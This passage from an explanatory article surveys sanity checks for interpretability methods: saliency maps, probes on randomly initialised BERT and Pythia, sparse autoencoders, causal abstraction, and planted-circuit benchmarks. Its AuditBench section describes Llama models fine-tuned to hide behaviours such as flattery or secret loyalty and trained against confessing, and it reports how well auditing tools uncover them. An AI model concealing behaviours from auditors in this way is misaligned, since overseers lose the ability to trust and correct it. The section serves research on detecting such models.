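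*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the choice of task can distort the result. When a picture contains only one object, a good heatmap of a trained network and a meaningless heatmap of a random one may both outline that object. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both highlighted the right object in these pictures and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

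The objection doesn't justify heatmaps that ignore the network. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation check as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Passing it isn't sufficient, because a program that used the network's weights only as a seed for random noise would also pass, since it would produce a different heatmap for every network.

### Probes on an untrained BERT

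In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because it tested many places and didn't correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and found components of its activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives, and a standard correction should remove them.

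A probe on the same random network predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. This is possible because a random network still gives "wonderful" the same starting vector every time, and some trace of that vector remains after the random layers. A probe that beats chance may therefore show only that the words of a review indicate its sentiment.

A better comparison is between the trained network and random ones. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis test. They repeat the whole analysis on *B* networks with random weights and count how many do at least as well as the trained one:

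$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B+1}$$

*T* is the method's measure of success, such as a probe's accuracy. If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random networks can be enough to get *p* below 0.05, since *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the trained network.

Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but they were not significantly better than probes on 100 random networks in any layer. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better than those on the random networks only in the middle layers.

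The researchers also repeated part of Gurnee and Tegmark's work on world maps with a Pythia model of 160 million parameters, keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45, and random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. Much of the map in this small model was therefore already in the embeddings, though the trained layers added to it. The much larger Llama-2 models could be different.

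The choice of control determines what a significant result means. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made a difference, while randomising all but the embeddings tests whether the later layers contribute anything. Shuffling the labels tests only whether the activations are related to the labels. A significant difference can also be tiny. If 100 random networks all score between 0.700 and 0.702, a trained network that scores 0.703 differs significantly from them.

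### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated each feature. In the larger models, these judgments were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones. When the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, accuracy fell to near chance.

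Features in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. A feature that responds only to the word "weather" is very easy to describe, so it gets a high score even if the network has learned nothing about weather. The score therefore measures how easy a feature is to describe, not whether training produced it. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks, and they cite a chess study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

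Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, the dictionary directions started at random and had to stay close to their starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, this SAE scored almost as well as ordinary ones:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
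| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near random" is looser than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 between each direction and its starting point. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can meet this requirement and still be

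$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

where *r* is the random starting direction and *t* is a learned direction perpendicular to it. That leaves plenty of room for learning. When they fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Single-feature probing held up much better, and at one setting it matched the ordinary SAE at 0.70. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one of them is likely to correlate with almost any topic. The probing score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions, while the editing score still separates learned directions from completely random ones.

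### An algorithm that fits any network

Interventions can also have this problem. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, look for the part of the activations that holds one of its variables, and swap that part between two inputs. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

A model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A simple algorithm determines whether the text repeats the first or second name, then returns the other one. If researchers take the variable that records which name is repeated from a sentence that repeats the first name and insert it here, the model should answer "Kristi".

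To find the variable, they train a reversible map φ that splits an activation into the variable *v* and a remainder *r*. With *v*ₛ from the other sentence, the edited activation is

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}(v_s,\; r)$$

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if φ can be any reversible function, under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task. In their experiments with flexible maps, the swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time even in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

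A random network's activations still identify the input, so a flexible enough map can compute the answer itself and set the activations so that the network outputs it. The proof doesn't guarantee that researchers can learn such a map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. Linear maps can't compute the answer as easily, and in Pythia 410M they came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained. But restricting φ to linear maps assumes that networks store variables linearly, which may not always be true. The criticism applies much less to Nanda and colleagues' edits to the Othello board, which only added a fixed direction for each square.

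### Networks with a planted answer

A method can pass a test on random networks and still miss the right answer when there is one. Tracr, a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what every component does. These networks are much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench narrows this gap by training transformers to carry out a known circuit. MIB mostly uses ordinary language models, and one of its tasks is to find the variable that holds the carry in addition. A supervised search for the right directions did best at locating such variables, and SAE features did no better than neurons.

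Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial data whose features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They made each example by adding up about 20 of these features. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, with BatchTopK finding 3 of the 3,200.

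When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, and nearly all the recovered features were common ones. Someone looking for a rare but dangerous concept could therefore miss it in an SAE with a good reconstruction score. The features in this test were active independently, which is unrealistic, but Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to be harder.

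### Finding hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They made four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in total, by combining two ways of teaching it (example conversations or documents describing the behaviour) with two kinds of extra training against confessing.

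An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent did 16 runs for every combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
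| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that someone else began, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three most successful tools examines the model's internals. Their advantage came from a second language model that wrote many varied prompts. Without it, they did no better than ordinary chat.

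Tools that use activations helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. They raised the average success rate on these targets from 40.2% to 46.9%. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful, while SAEs helped little on any type of model. Continuing raw text reached a success rate of 86.6% on the easiest targets, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

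These numbers measure the combined performance of an agent and a tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed relevant evidence but didn't help, because the agent rarely used them, couldn't separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from it. A more capable agent might make better use of SAE features. Ten guesses also make it easier to name a behaviour as common as flattery by chance. Running the agent on the original Llama and counting how often its guesses included each behaviour would provide a useful baseline.

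Fine-tuning may also leave traces that naturally acquired behaviour does not. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work in which simple methods recovered the subject of the documents used to train such models. Success on planted behaviours could therefore overstate how well a tool would work on a model that became deceptive on its own.

### When several explanations fit

A planted answer may not be the only correct one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One can describe XOR as "either input but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both descriptions give the same outputs but use different intermediate steps.

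The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so the researchers could check every possible group of neurons. Both of the candidate algorithms they tested fitted the network perfectly under swaps of their variables, each in several places. The researchers also found many circuits that computed XOR on their own, and several consistent interpretations of a single circuit. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, meaning that the evidence doesn't determine a single answer.

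Redundancy is a common cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two components, *A* and *B*, each copy an input *X* that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

As with "excellent" and "superb" in the film review, ablating either one alone has no effect, so neither seems to matter. Language models can behave similarly when other components compensate for an ablated one, which researchers call the hydra effect.

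A search for circuits, by contrast, finds too many answers, because *A* alone, *B* alone, and both together all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between *A* and *B*, because they are the same size. If the researcher sets *A* to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, but the circuit with only *B* wrongly predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 rules out the circuit with only *A* in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

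*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes non-identifiability from three other kinds of error. The first, estimation error, comes from chance, limited data or arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights. It may explain why SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. The second, misspecification, means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits poorly, as linear probes did when trained to label Othello discs as black or white. The third is measuring one thing and making a claim about another, such as taking a successful probe as proof that the network uses the property. More data and repeated runs reduce estimation error, and comparisons with random networks expose many mismatched claims, but neither helps with non-identifiability, where two incompatible circuits fit all the available evidence equally well.

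One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it is useful for a stated purpose. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* largely adopts it, proposing that researchers specify which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. For example, the circuit with *A* alone is enough for someone who only wants to predict the two-component network's output, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour also needs to know about *B*.

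A useful method still needs a control. A probe that finds negative film reviews may be worth using even if a probe on a random network would work equally well, but its success would then be no evidence of what the language model had learned about sentiment.
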